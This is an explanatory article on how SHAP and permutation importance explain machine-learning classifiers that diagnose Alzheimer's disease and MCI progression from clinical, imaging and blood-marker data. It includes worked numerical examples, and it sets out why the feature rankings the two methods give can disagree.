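# SHAP and permutation importance as explanations of machine-learning diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease, and where they disagree

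## Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from a table of clinical data

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, a decline in memory and thinking severe enough that a person can no longer live independently. Researchers use tables of clinical data to train classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign a label, which here is the diagnosis. Each row of the table is a person, and each column is a feature, such as a memory score or the volume of a brain structure. The more complex classifiers are hard to interpret directly, so researchers add an explanation method. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits each person's prediction into contributions from the features. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature's values are shuffled among people. Both methods can rank the features, but their rankings often differ, even for the same model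 and patients.

### Normal, impaired, demented

Most of the datasets use three labels: cognitively normal (CN), mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and dementia diagnosed as Alzheimer's disease (AD). People with MCI have declined more than their age would explain, but not enough to interfere significantly with daily life, according to *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, a systematic review of models that predict dementia by Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues (2025). Telling MCI from dementia therefore requires knowing how well a person manages daily life, not just their memory score.

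The most commonly reported estimates are that 10 to 15% of people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) progress to dementia each year. The rest may stay as they are for years, and some recover. In *Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Bloch and Friedrich (2022) used the records of 853 people with MCI from one large cohort. Of these, 319 later received a lasting diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease (progressive MCI, or pMCI), and 400 kept the MCI diagnosis at every later visit (stable MCI, or sMCI). They excluded 96 people whose diagnosis reverted and 38 who never came back.

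Telling sMCI from pMCI at the first visit is more useful than separating healthy people from people with dementia, since a doctor can mostly see that difference already. Vermeulen and colleagues point out that a reliable forecast for someone with MCI could help to select participants for drug trials and to start care planning early. Telling the two MCI groups apart is also much harder. In Bloch and Friedrich's data, they had almost the same average age at the outset and the same average score on a standard dementia rating. The labels are also provisional, since a person who counts as stable after two years may progress in the fourth.

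Studies usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A 2026 review, *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders*, reports that the best AUCs in high-quality studies of progression from mild cognitive impairment are about 0.80 to 0.85. For distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, Bloch and Friedrich obtained AUCs close to 1 when their models included cognitive test scores.

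### Two meanings of "Alzheimer's disease"

The AD label in these tables nearly always comes from a clinician's assessment. Of the 38 studies in Vermeulen and colleagues' review that reported their criteria for dementia, 36 used the 1984 criteria for "probable" Alzheimer's disease, which are based on clinical features.

*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) offers a competing biological definition, based on plaques of the protein amyloid and tangles of the protein tau in the brain. Under these criteria, a person has the disease once certain biomarkers are abnormal, with or without symptoms. The qualifying tests are an amyloid PET scan, specific measurements in cerebrospinal fluid, and blood tests that detect abnormal amyloid with at least 90% accuracy in the people they are intended for. The leading blood marker is p-tau217,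 a form of tau with a phosphate group attached at a particular site.

The clinical and biological definitions of Alzheimer's disease can classify the same person differently. Jack and colleagues found 252 people in a national autopsy database who had moderate or frequent plaques but had shown no impairment on the dementia rating. A table of clinical labels would list most such people as normal. Conversely, clinicians can diagnose Alzheimer's in someone who does not meet the biological definition, because other brain diseases can produce the symptoms they associate with it.

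The dispute over definitions was still open in 2026. The International Working Group, a rival panel of experts, requires a matching clinical picture as well as positive biomarkers, and regards people with positive tests and intact cognition as only "at risk". *From clinical judgment to biology*, a clinician's 2026 opinion article, considers that position more prudent for practice, while Terman (2026), in *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*, treats the two frameworks as still in tension. Both groups reserve clinical diagnosis for people with symptoms, so their practical advice differs less than their definitions. The 2024 criteria are also not a practice guideline, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* page.

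No blood test for Alzheimer's disease had regulatory approval when the 2024 diagnostic criteria appeared. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first, which measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid, in May 2025 and a p-tau181 test in October 2025, according to the Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026). Two more followed within a week in August 2026. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) describes the latest, Elecsys pTau217, as a single-marker test that can help rule amyloid pathology in or out in patients with signs of cognitive impairment. Most of the cohort labels used to train classifiers predate all four tests, so a model trained on them predicts a clinician's diagnosis of a syndrome.

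### What the columns contain

Cognitive tests are usually the most informative data. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short 30-point questionnaire on orientation, memory, attention and language. In the Australian cohort that Bloch and Friedrich used, healthy people averaged 28.7, people with MCI 27.1 and people with AD 20.5, so the test distinguishes dementia from healthy aging well but MCI poorly. In story recall, which is more demanding, a person retells a short story right after an examiner reads it out (immediate recall) and again after a delay (delayed recall).

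Two other instruments record how a person functions. For the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then grades areas such as memory, orientation, judgment and community affairs. The overall rating runs from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The Functional Activities Questionnaire (FAQ) covers everyday tasks such as paying bills, preparing taxes and travelling alone. Clinicians also use some of these instruments to help make the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict. Bloch and Friedrich left the CDR out of their tables because it is strongly associated with the label, but *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease* (Guillén and Frias-Martinez, 2026) includes it in the data.

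The ε4 variant of the *APOE* gene (ApoE4) raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and the main genetic feature is the number of copies a person carries. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so this number is 0, 1 or 2. In Bloch and Friedrich's main cohort, 28.5% of the healthy participants carried at least one copy of ApoE4, compared with 43% of the sMCI group and 66% of the pMCI group. The number helps distinguish the groups, but it is a weak guide to any one person, since about a third of those who progressed carried no copies.

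Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) supplies the most columns. Software divides the scan into regions and measures the volume of each, including the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex, which shrink in Alzheimer's disease. Bloch and Friedrich started with 103 volumes and divided them by the size of the skull cavity, because a large head can otherwise mask shrinkage. They then took the sum, difference and ratio of each left-right pair and ended up with 152 MRI features, many of them correlated.

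Blood (plasma) markers are the newest addition. Besides p-tau217 and p-tau181, the usual ones are the ratio of two forms of amyloid (Aβ42/40); neurofilament light chain (NfL), a sign of nerve-cell damage; and GFAP, a protein from the brain's support cells. *Blood biomarkers and artificial intelligence* (Xu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies that fed such markers to machine-learning models, and rates p-tau217 the best single marker for primary screening. The amyloid ratio does less well in blood because it differs by only 10 to 15% between people with and without amyloid pathology, compared with about 50% in cerebrospinal fluid (figures from Jack and colleagues).

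### Who is in the data

Four cohorts supply much of the data. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private partnership launched in 2003, recruits at more than 60 sites in the United States and Canada. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) began in 2006 and focuses on the early stages of the disease; about half of its healthy participants report memory problems. The third release of the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS-3) combines participants from several studies at Washington University in St. Louis, none with a Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) above 1. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools data from standardised visits to research centres across the United States. Its dataset covered 53,318 people and 195,196 visits when Guillén and Frias-Martinez downloaded it in March 2025.

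The table shows the groups that Bloch and Friedrich used for the first three cohorts and those that Guillén and Frias-Martinez used for NACC, where one person can contribute many visits.

| Cohort | CN | MCI | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 512 people | 853 people | 335 people |
| AIBL | 446 people | 95 people | 71 people |
| OASIS-3 | 704 people | 19 people | 198 people |
| NACC | 94,933 visits | 34,106 visits | 57,590 visits |

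These participants are research volunteers and may differ from patients at an ordinary clinic. Most studies also rely on the same dataset. Of the 62 prediction studies in Vermeulen and colleagues' review, 55 used ADNI, and only 15 tested a model on a separate cohort. When Bloch and Friedrich trained models on ADNI to tell CN from MCI, the best accuracy was about 92% on held-out ADNI participants, but 69% on AIBL and 55% on OASIS-3. Labelling every participant CN would have been 82% accurate on AIBL and 97% accurate on OASIS-3. Part of the drop must come from the mix of diagnoses, since MCI is the largest group in ADNI and a tiny one in OASIS-3. An explanation of a model that transfers this poorly describes, at best, how the model behaves on the cohort it was trained on.

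### How the classifiers use the table

Logistic regression multiplies each feature's value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get *z*. The probability of AD is 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The weights are easy to interpret. If delayed recall has a weight of −0.5 on a standardised scale, then a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of AD by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, whatever the other features are. The model is limited because, unless the researcher adds terms that combine features, a low recall score changes the odds by the same factor whether a person's hippocampus is large or small.

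A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is delayed recall below 8?" and then "is hippocampal volume below some threshold?", with a label at the end of each path. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the people and considers only a random subset of features at each split, so the trees make different errors. The forest predicts the label that most of its trees assign. A small tree can be drawn on a page and read, but many of Bloch and Friedrich's forests had 1,250 trees, too many to read this way.

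Gradient boosting also combines trees, but builds them in sequence. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree adds a small correction for the errors that remain. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used versions. Guillén and Frias-Martinez used an automated tool to pick the best algorithm for each of eight tasks. It chose XGBoost or LightGBM for four of them, including separating CN from AD, and extra trees, a method similar to the random forest, for the other four.

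A support vector machine represents each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. Only the people nearest the boundary, called the support vectors, determine its position. A mathematical function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve, which helps when a straight boundary can't separate the groups well. However, a model with a curved boundary doesn't have a single weight for each feature.

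More complex models do not always classify better. In Bloch and Friedrich's study, a single decision tree given cognitive scores correctly classified every CN and AD participant in the ADNI test set, which suggests that those scores are closely tied to the diagnosis. Without the scores, the best models, including a random forest, reached about 92% accuracy.

### One patient or a whole group

An explanation of a model can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one person, such as why the model gave a 74-year-old woman a 70% probability of AD. SHAP gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it raised or lowered that probability. Her poor delayed recall might have raised it a lot, and her large hippocampus might have lowered it slightly. A global explanation ranks the features over a whole group by a single number each, called their global importance. *Interpreting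 artificial intelligence models* (Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud, 2024), a review of explanation methods in Alzheimer's detection, matches these levels to two common SHAP charts, the force plot for a single prediction and the summary plot for a dataset.

To rank features globally with SHAP, researchers average the absolute values of each feature's attributions over many people. If they kept the signs, a feature that raises the predicted risk for half the group and lowers it for the other half could average out to zero. Permutation importance is already global because it measures the model's performance over a group, so it cannot explain an individual patient's prediction. The two methods can therefore be compared only by their global rankings. These rankings may not hold for each patient, and a feature that matters greatly for a few people can rank low. For example, only 2.3% of healthy ADNI participants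 carry two copies of ApoE4, so even a strong effect of the second copy would barely change an average over that group.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose that the two methods rank five features of the same model as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | SHAP rank | Permutation rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed recall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FAQ | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
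| MMSE | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hippocampal volume | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ApoE4 count | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For *n* features without ties, Spearman's rho equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

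Kendall's tau compares how the two methods order each pair of features. The five features form ten pairs, and the methods agree on the order of eight. They disagree on whether FAQ ranks above MMSE and whether FAQ ranks above hippocampal volume. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is often lower than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not directly comparable.

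Top-*k* overlap compares only the first *k* features in each list. The SHAP top three are delayed recall, FAQ and MMSE; the permutation top three are delayed recall, MMSE and hippocampal volume. The lists share two of their three features, an overlap of 0.67. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. This index can seem low even when the lists mostly agree. For example, two top-ten lists with seven features in common have a Jaccard index of 7/13, about 0.54.

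The choice of features can change the result more than the choice of formula. Alongside the ordinary rho, Guillén and Frias-Martinez report a "robust" version that uses only features found in both top-ten lists. Applying that rule to the top three above drops FAQ, the feature on which the methods disagree most, and keeps delayed recall and MMSE, which both methods rank in the same order. Rho then rises from 0.7 to 1.

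Short lists can also agree by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 14 have a rho of 0.7 or more with any given ranking, so a random order has a nearly 12% chance of reaching that level. Because all of these measures ignore the sizes of the importances, swapping the two weakest features lowers rho and tau as much as swapping the two strongest, even if the weakest hardly affect the model.

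## How SHAP divides one patient's prediction among the features

SHAP explains a prediction by comparing it with an average prediction and dividing the difference among the features. In an invented example, a scorecard estimates the probability that a person has Alzheimer's disease from three features: failed delayed recall (M), a small hippocampus (H) and at least one copy of ApoE4 (A). Each feature equals 1 if the person has it and 0 if not.

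Score = 0.10 + 0.40M + 0.20H + 0.10A + 0.10MH

The last term adds 0.10 only for people with both failed recall and a small hippocampus. Half of all people have each feature, independently of the other two, so the average score is 0.475. A patient who fails the recall test and has a small hippocampus but no copy of ApoE4 scores 0.80. SHAP divides the difference between this score and the average, 0.325, among the three features.

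The coefficients alone don't show how to divide the prediction among the features. Having no copy of ApoE4 adds nothing to the patient's sum, but the sum is still lower than an otherwise identical carrier's. The 0.10 for the combination of M and H doesn't belong to either one alone.

### The Shapley value

SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together should share it. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 in *A Value for n-Person Games*. Players join the game one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the group's earnings by joining. That amount can depend on who joined earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order to get the player's Shapley value. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the group's earnings.

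Most models need a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in an absent feature with values from other people (the background data) and averages the model's outputs. For example, if only the patient's failed recall is known, the average score over all combinations of H and A is 0.70. The table gives the average for every set of known features.

| Known about the patient | Average score |
|---|---|
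| Nothing | 0.475 |
| M = 1 | 0.70 |
| H = 1 | 0.60 |
| A = 0 | 0.425 |
| M = 1, H = 1 | 0.85 |
| M = 1, A = 0 | 0.65 |
| H = 1, A = 0 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Three features can join in six orders. In the order M, H, A, the average goes from 0.475 to 0.70, then to 0.85, then to 0.80, so M receives 0.225, H receives 0.15 and A receives −0.05.

| Order | M | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, H, A | 0.225 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
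| M, A, H | 0.225 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| A, M, H | 0.225 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| H, M, A | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| H, A, M | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| A, H, M | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| **SHAP value** | **0.2375** | **0.1375** | **−0.05** |

Whichever of M and H joins later receives more, because it completes the combination. Averaging over all the orders in which features can join splits that extra amount equally between them.

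The general formula for *n* features groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average output when only those features are known. The fraction with the factorials is the weight of each set, equal to the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. For M, the sets are the empty set, {H}, {A} and {H, A}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 0.225/3 + 0.25/6 + 0.225/6 + 0.25/3, which is again 0.2375.

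### Why this rule and not another

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a mathematical argument for it. They considered all methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature, and showed that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

- Local accuracy: the average output plus the attributions equals the prediction. For the patient, 0.475 + 0.2375 + 0.1375 − 0.05 = 0.80.
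- Missingness: a feature that never changes v, whatever else is known, receives zero.
- Consistency: if someone alters the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution can't fall. Raising the coefficient of M from 0.40 to 0.50, for instance, raises the patient's attribution for M to 0.2875.

Simpler methods tend to lack the consistency property. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) examined an older method, Saabas values, which follows a person down a decision tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. The method considers features only in the order the tree splits on them, so making a model depend more on a feature can lower that feature's Saabas value.

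The uniqueness proof takes v as given. It doesn't determine what the model should output when a feature is absent, and different choices give different SHAP values for the same model and patient.

### From one patient to everyone

The attributions for M and H each depend on both features because of the combination term. Each row of this table covers a quarter of the population.

| Recall | Hippocampus | SHAP value of M | SHAP value of H |
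|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Small | 0.2375 | 0.1375 |
| Failed | Normal | 0.2125 | −0.1375 |
| Passed | Small | −0.2375 | 0.1125 |
| Passed | Normal | −0.2125 | −0.1125 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.225 for recall (M) and 0.125 for hippocampus (H). For ApoE4 (A), the SHAP value is 0.05 for carriers and −0.05 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.05. The global ranking is therefore recall, hippocampus, ApoE4.

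These averages don't show how much of a feature's importance comes from its combination with others. Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own contribution from that of its combinations with other features. For the patient who scores 0.80, M on its own contributes 0.225, H on its own contributes 0.125, and their combination contributes 0.025. Ordinary SHAP splits the 0.025 equally between M and H.

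### Interventional and conditional SHAP

SHAP can fill in absent features in two main ways. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data regardless of the patient's known values, so it may pair the patient's failed recall with the large hippocampus of a healthy volunteer. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where f is the model, x_S holds the patient's known values, X_rest holds the drawn values, and E is the average over those draws.

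Conditional SHAP draws values for the absent features only from people who match the patient on the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If the patient failed recall, it uses the hippocampal volumes of other people who failed recall. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, that the interventional and conditional definitions agree only when the features are independent, as they are in the scorecard.

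Real memory scores and brain volumes are not independent. Suppose that half of people still fail recall and half have a small hippocampus, but 80% have either both problems or neither. The average score is now 0.49, and the patient's attributions depend on which definition is used.

| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| H | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| A | −0.05 | −0.05 |

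Under the conditional definition, a small hippocampus raises the expected score partly because patients who have one are more likely to fail at recall. The feature with the smaller direct effect therefore receives some of the credit for the feature with the larger effect.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme example of this. The model's output is the first of two features, and the second always has the same value as the first. Both are 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to the first feature and nothing to the second, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each. Similarly, if delayed and immediate recall scores always matched, conditional SHAP would credit them equally even for a classifier that used only delayed recall. This doesn't violate missingness, because knowing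 the second feature changes v, but it means that a nonzero conditional attribution doesn't prove that the model uses a feature.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to estimate, so they approximated them by assuming that the features are independent. That approximation is the interventional definition, which Janzing and colleagues argue is the right one. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between memory and brain volume, so the relevant question is how the output changes when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone.

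*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared interventional and conditional SHAP values on loan applications. It changed applicants' features in the order of their SHAP values and recorded the predicted odds of default. The predicted odds fell much more when interventional values set the order than when conditional values did. The experiment measured the model's output, not actual repayment, so it supports using interventional SHAP to find out what drives a classifier, but not to learn about the world the data describe.

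The drawback of the interventional definition is that it requires running the model on combinations of values that may not occur in any real person. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) rejects the definition for that reason.

### Kernel SHAP

The formula needs v for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Three features give 8 sets, twelve give 4,096 and twenty give more than a million. An early method, Shapley regression values, retrained the model for each set. Li and Ting describe how Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, Shapley sampling values, made the calculation practical. It keeps the original model, fills in absent features from background data and samples only some of the sets.

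Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee developed, also works with any model but needs fewer model runs for similar accuracy. It estimates all the attributions together in four steps:

1. Choose a set of features to keep at the patient's values, called a coalition.
2. Fill in the other features from each person in the background data, run the model on every resulting row and average the outputs.
3. Repeat this for many coalitions.
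4. Fit a linear regression that predicts those averages from which features were kept. The regression's coefficients are the SHAP values.

The regression gives each coalition a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where *k* is the number of features kept and C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With twelve features, a coalition that keeps one or eleven of them has about 250 times the weight of a coalition that keeps six. Very small coalitions show what a feature does almost alone, and very large ones show what it adds to a nearly complete record. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the average output exactly for the empty coalition and the patient's prediction exactly for the full one.

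On the scorecard, the six remaining coalitions happen to have equal weights. The best fit has coefficients of 0.2375, 0.1375 and −0.05, the same as the Shapley values. It matches two of the six averages exactly and overestimates the other four by 0.0125, because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce the combination term. Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, but if it samples coalitions, its results contain some random error and can differ slightly between runs.

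SHAP can also be slow to compute. Bloch and Friedrich used Kernel SHAP with their whole training set as background data. For a random forest with twelve features, explaining one person's prediction took about 48 seconds, and explaining the predictions for all 747 participants took almost ten hours. They note that clustering similar people in the background data would shorten this.

### TreeSHAP

Shapley values can be calculated faster for random forests and gradient-boosted trees. A forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, and Shapley values average in the same way, so an algorithm can compute exact values for each tree and average them, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains. Only the features on the path to a given endpoint of a tree affect the result there, so the algorithm doesn't have to try every coalition separately.

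Lundberg and colleagues showed that their TreeSHAP algorithm's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of endpoints per tree and the square of the depth, rather than exponentially with the number of features. They tested it on records of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features. Methods that work with any model would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions precisely. TreeSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than these methods on moderately sized models and had no sampling error. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) introduced an algorithm whose running time grows with the depth instead of its square.

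TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features differently. The path-dependent version needs no separate background data. It follows the patient's branch at a split on a known feature, but takes both branches at a split on an absent one, weighting each by the number of training participants who went that way.

The interventional version compares the patient with one background person at a time. It follows a single branch when both people would take it, and explores both branches when they would take different ones. It then averages the results over all the background people. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background people in their experiments.

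A small decision tree shows how much the version of SHAP can matter. Of 100 invented training participants, 40 have both failed recall and a small hippocampus, 10 have only failed recall, 10 have only a small hippocampus, and 40 have neither. The tree predicts 0.9 for people with both problems, 0.5 for those with only failed recall, and 0.2 for everyone who passed the recall test. The average prediction is 0.51, so for a patient with both problems, SHAP divides the remaining 0.39 between the two features.

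The same predictions can come from a tree that splits on recall first or from one that splits on the hippocampus first.

| Method | Recall | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, recall split first | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Path-dependent, hippocampus split first | 0.165 | 0.225 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.225 | 0.165 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP reverses the ranking even though the two trees make identical predictions for everyone. Suppose we know only that the patient's hippocampus is small. In the tree that splits on recall first, half of the participants went down each branch of that split, so the algorithm calculates 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. But 40 of the 50 people with a small hippocampus failed recall, so the true conditional average is 0.76. The algorithm gets 0.76 only in the other tree, which splits on the hippocampus before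 recall.

*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an unstated assumption that the feature at a split is independent of the remaining features. Trees in a large forest split in different orders, which probably evens out some of the effect but is not guaranteed to remove it. Interventional TreeSHAP avoids the problem because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the "feature_perturbation" setting in the SHAP software selects the version, and the default at that time was interventional. A study that reports only "TreeSHAP values" therefore does not identify the version, which readers need to know to interpret the ranking.

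### How background data change the numbers

Every SHAP value is relative to a background group of people, so the patient with a score of 0.80 would receive different attributions with each group. Features within each background group are independent.

| Background data | Average score | M | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.475 | 0.2375 | 0.1375 | −0.05 |
| Memory clinic where 90% fail recall | 0.655 | 0.0475 | 0.1475 | −0.05 |
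| One person with none of the three features | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |

When the patient is compared with the general population, failed recall is the most important feature. When the comparison is with others at the memory clinic, where nearly everyone fails the test, failed recall barely distinguishes the patient, and the small hippocampus comes first. The model and the patient are the same in both rows. ApoE4 receives zero in the last row because neither the patient nor the comparison person has it.

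The choice of background data matters for Alzheimer's cohorts because their mixes of diagnoses differ so much. If the background data come mainly from healthy people, SHAP highlights the features that distinguish the patient from them. People with MCI are a more useful comparison when the question is whether the patient will progress.

### Probability or log-odds

A model can output a probability, *p*, or the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Logistic regression adds its terms to get *z*, which is on the log-odds scale, and boosted trees for two-group classification normally add their terms on that scale too. Random forests usually output a probability.

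On the log-odds scale, the patient's 0.80 becomes 1.39 and the population average is −0.11. With the whole population again as background, the SHAP values are 1.13 for M, 0.71 for H and −0.34 for A. The features rank in the same order as before, but A's attribution is now 30% of the size of M's, compared with 21% in probabilities. A fixed change in log-odds moves the probability most near 0.5 and very little near 0 or 1, so the two scales give different weight to people whose predictions are extreme.

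Log-odds are harder to read, but they convert into multiples of the odds, as logistic regression weights do. Failed recall multiplies this patient's odds by about 3.1, the small hippocampus by about 2.0 and the absence of ApoE4 by about 0.71.

They also make logistic regression easy to explain. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If standardised delayed recall has a weight of −0.5, a patient who scores two standard deviations below average receives a SHAP value of +1.0 for it.

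Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple, exact way to convert SHAP values from log-odds to probabilities. Their interventional algorithm can approximate SHAP values for the probability by working through the background people one by one. Mean absolute SHAP values from an XGBoost model in log-odds are not comparable in size to those from a random forest in probabilities, although their rankings can be compared. Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report such choices along with the attributions, since the numbers have no meaning without them.

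### Reading a real patient's explanation

Bloch and Friedrich published the explanation for ADNI participant 027_S_1387, who was 85.6 years old and had MCI. Their random forest used MRI volumes, demographic data, the ApoE4 count and cognitive scores to separate stable from progressive MCI. It gave this patient a 0.735 probability of belonging to the progressive group. The patient did belong to that group, and the patient's record was not in the training data.

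SHAP started from the forest's average prediction, 0.445. This is almost exactly the share of progressive cases among the participants with stable or progressive MCI, 319 out of 719. The SHAP values of the twelve features added up to the remaining 0.29 of the patient's prediction.

The volume of the inferior parietal lobules, regions towards the back of the brain on each side, raised this patient's predicted risk the most, by 0.12. The patient's volume was fairly small, at 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. A delayed recall score of 3 also raised the prediction. Across all participants, however, this forest's two most important features by mean absolute SHAP were the volume of the amygdalae and delayed recall, so the global ranking would not have shown which feature most raised this patient's predicted risk.

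The value of 0.12 means that, on average over the coalitions, using this patient's parietal volume in place of other participants' volumes raised the forest's output by 12 percentage points. It doesn't follow that the small volume raised the patient's actual risk of dementia by that amount, or that a doctor who saw only the MRI scan should add 12 points to an estimate.

Age lowered the prediction by 0.03, which Bloch and Friedrich call surprising, since the risk of Alzheimer's rises with age. One possible reason is that brains also shrink in normal aging, so a small volume is weaker evidence of the disease at 85 than at 65, and a forest can learn that pattern. The background data may also contribute. Kernel SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, so many of the rows used to compute the −0.03 combine an age of 85.6 with the brain volumes and memory scores of people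 in their early seventies.

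## How permutation importance and the models' own importances are computed

Permutation importance is based on a model's mistakes, so it needs the true diagnoses, which SHAP does not. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on a table of people with known diagnoses and compute its error.
2. Shuffle one column among the people. Leave the other columns and the diagnoses in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, without retraining it, and compute the error again.
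4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles and average the errors.
5. Subtract the original error from that average. The difference is the feature's importance.

The researcher then restores the column and moves on to the next one. A shuffled column still contains the same values, so the same number of people fail the recall test, but failing is no longer related to having the disease.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a description of a software package for feature importance, write the quantity as a difference in expected loss:

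PIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f is the model, Y is the true diagnosis, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. If L is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. For a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, the importance is the original score minus the score after shuffling.

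### The scorecard again

The scorecard from the SHAP example adds points for failed recall (M), a small hippocampus (H) and ApoE4 (A). Suppose that people have AD exactly when M = 1, and that the model predicts AD at a score of 0.50 or above. People who fail recall score at least 0.50, and everyone else scores at most 0.40, so the model's accuracy is 1.

Shuffling M gives each person an even chance of receiving the wrong value, so accuracy falls to 0.5 on average. Shuffling H or A changes the scores but never moves anyone across the 0.50 threshold.

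| Feature | Permutation importance (accuracy) | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| H | 0 | 0.125 |
| A | 0 | 0.05 |

SHAP and permutation importance both rank recall first. SHAP also ranks the hippocampus above ApoE4, while permutation importance gives both of these features zero. The results differ because SHAP measures how much each feature changes the model's score, and permutation importance measures how many more mistakes the model makes when a feature's values are shuffled.

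### From random forests to any model

Permutation importance began as a by-product of the random forest. Each tree is trained on a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the people. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, used these "out-of-bag" people as a test set. For each tree, he shuffled one feature's values among them, ran them down the tree and recorded its votes. He then compared the forest's majority vote for each person with the true class and reported the percentage rise in the error rate.

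In one of his examples, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from how each voted on 16 issues. Shuffling the values for a single issue tripled the error. A forest trained on only that issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16, so in this case the top-ranked feature was enough by itself.

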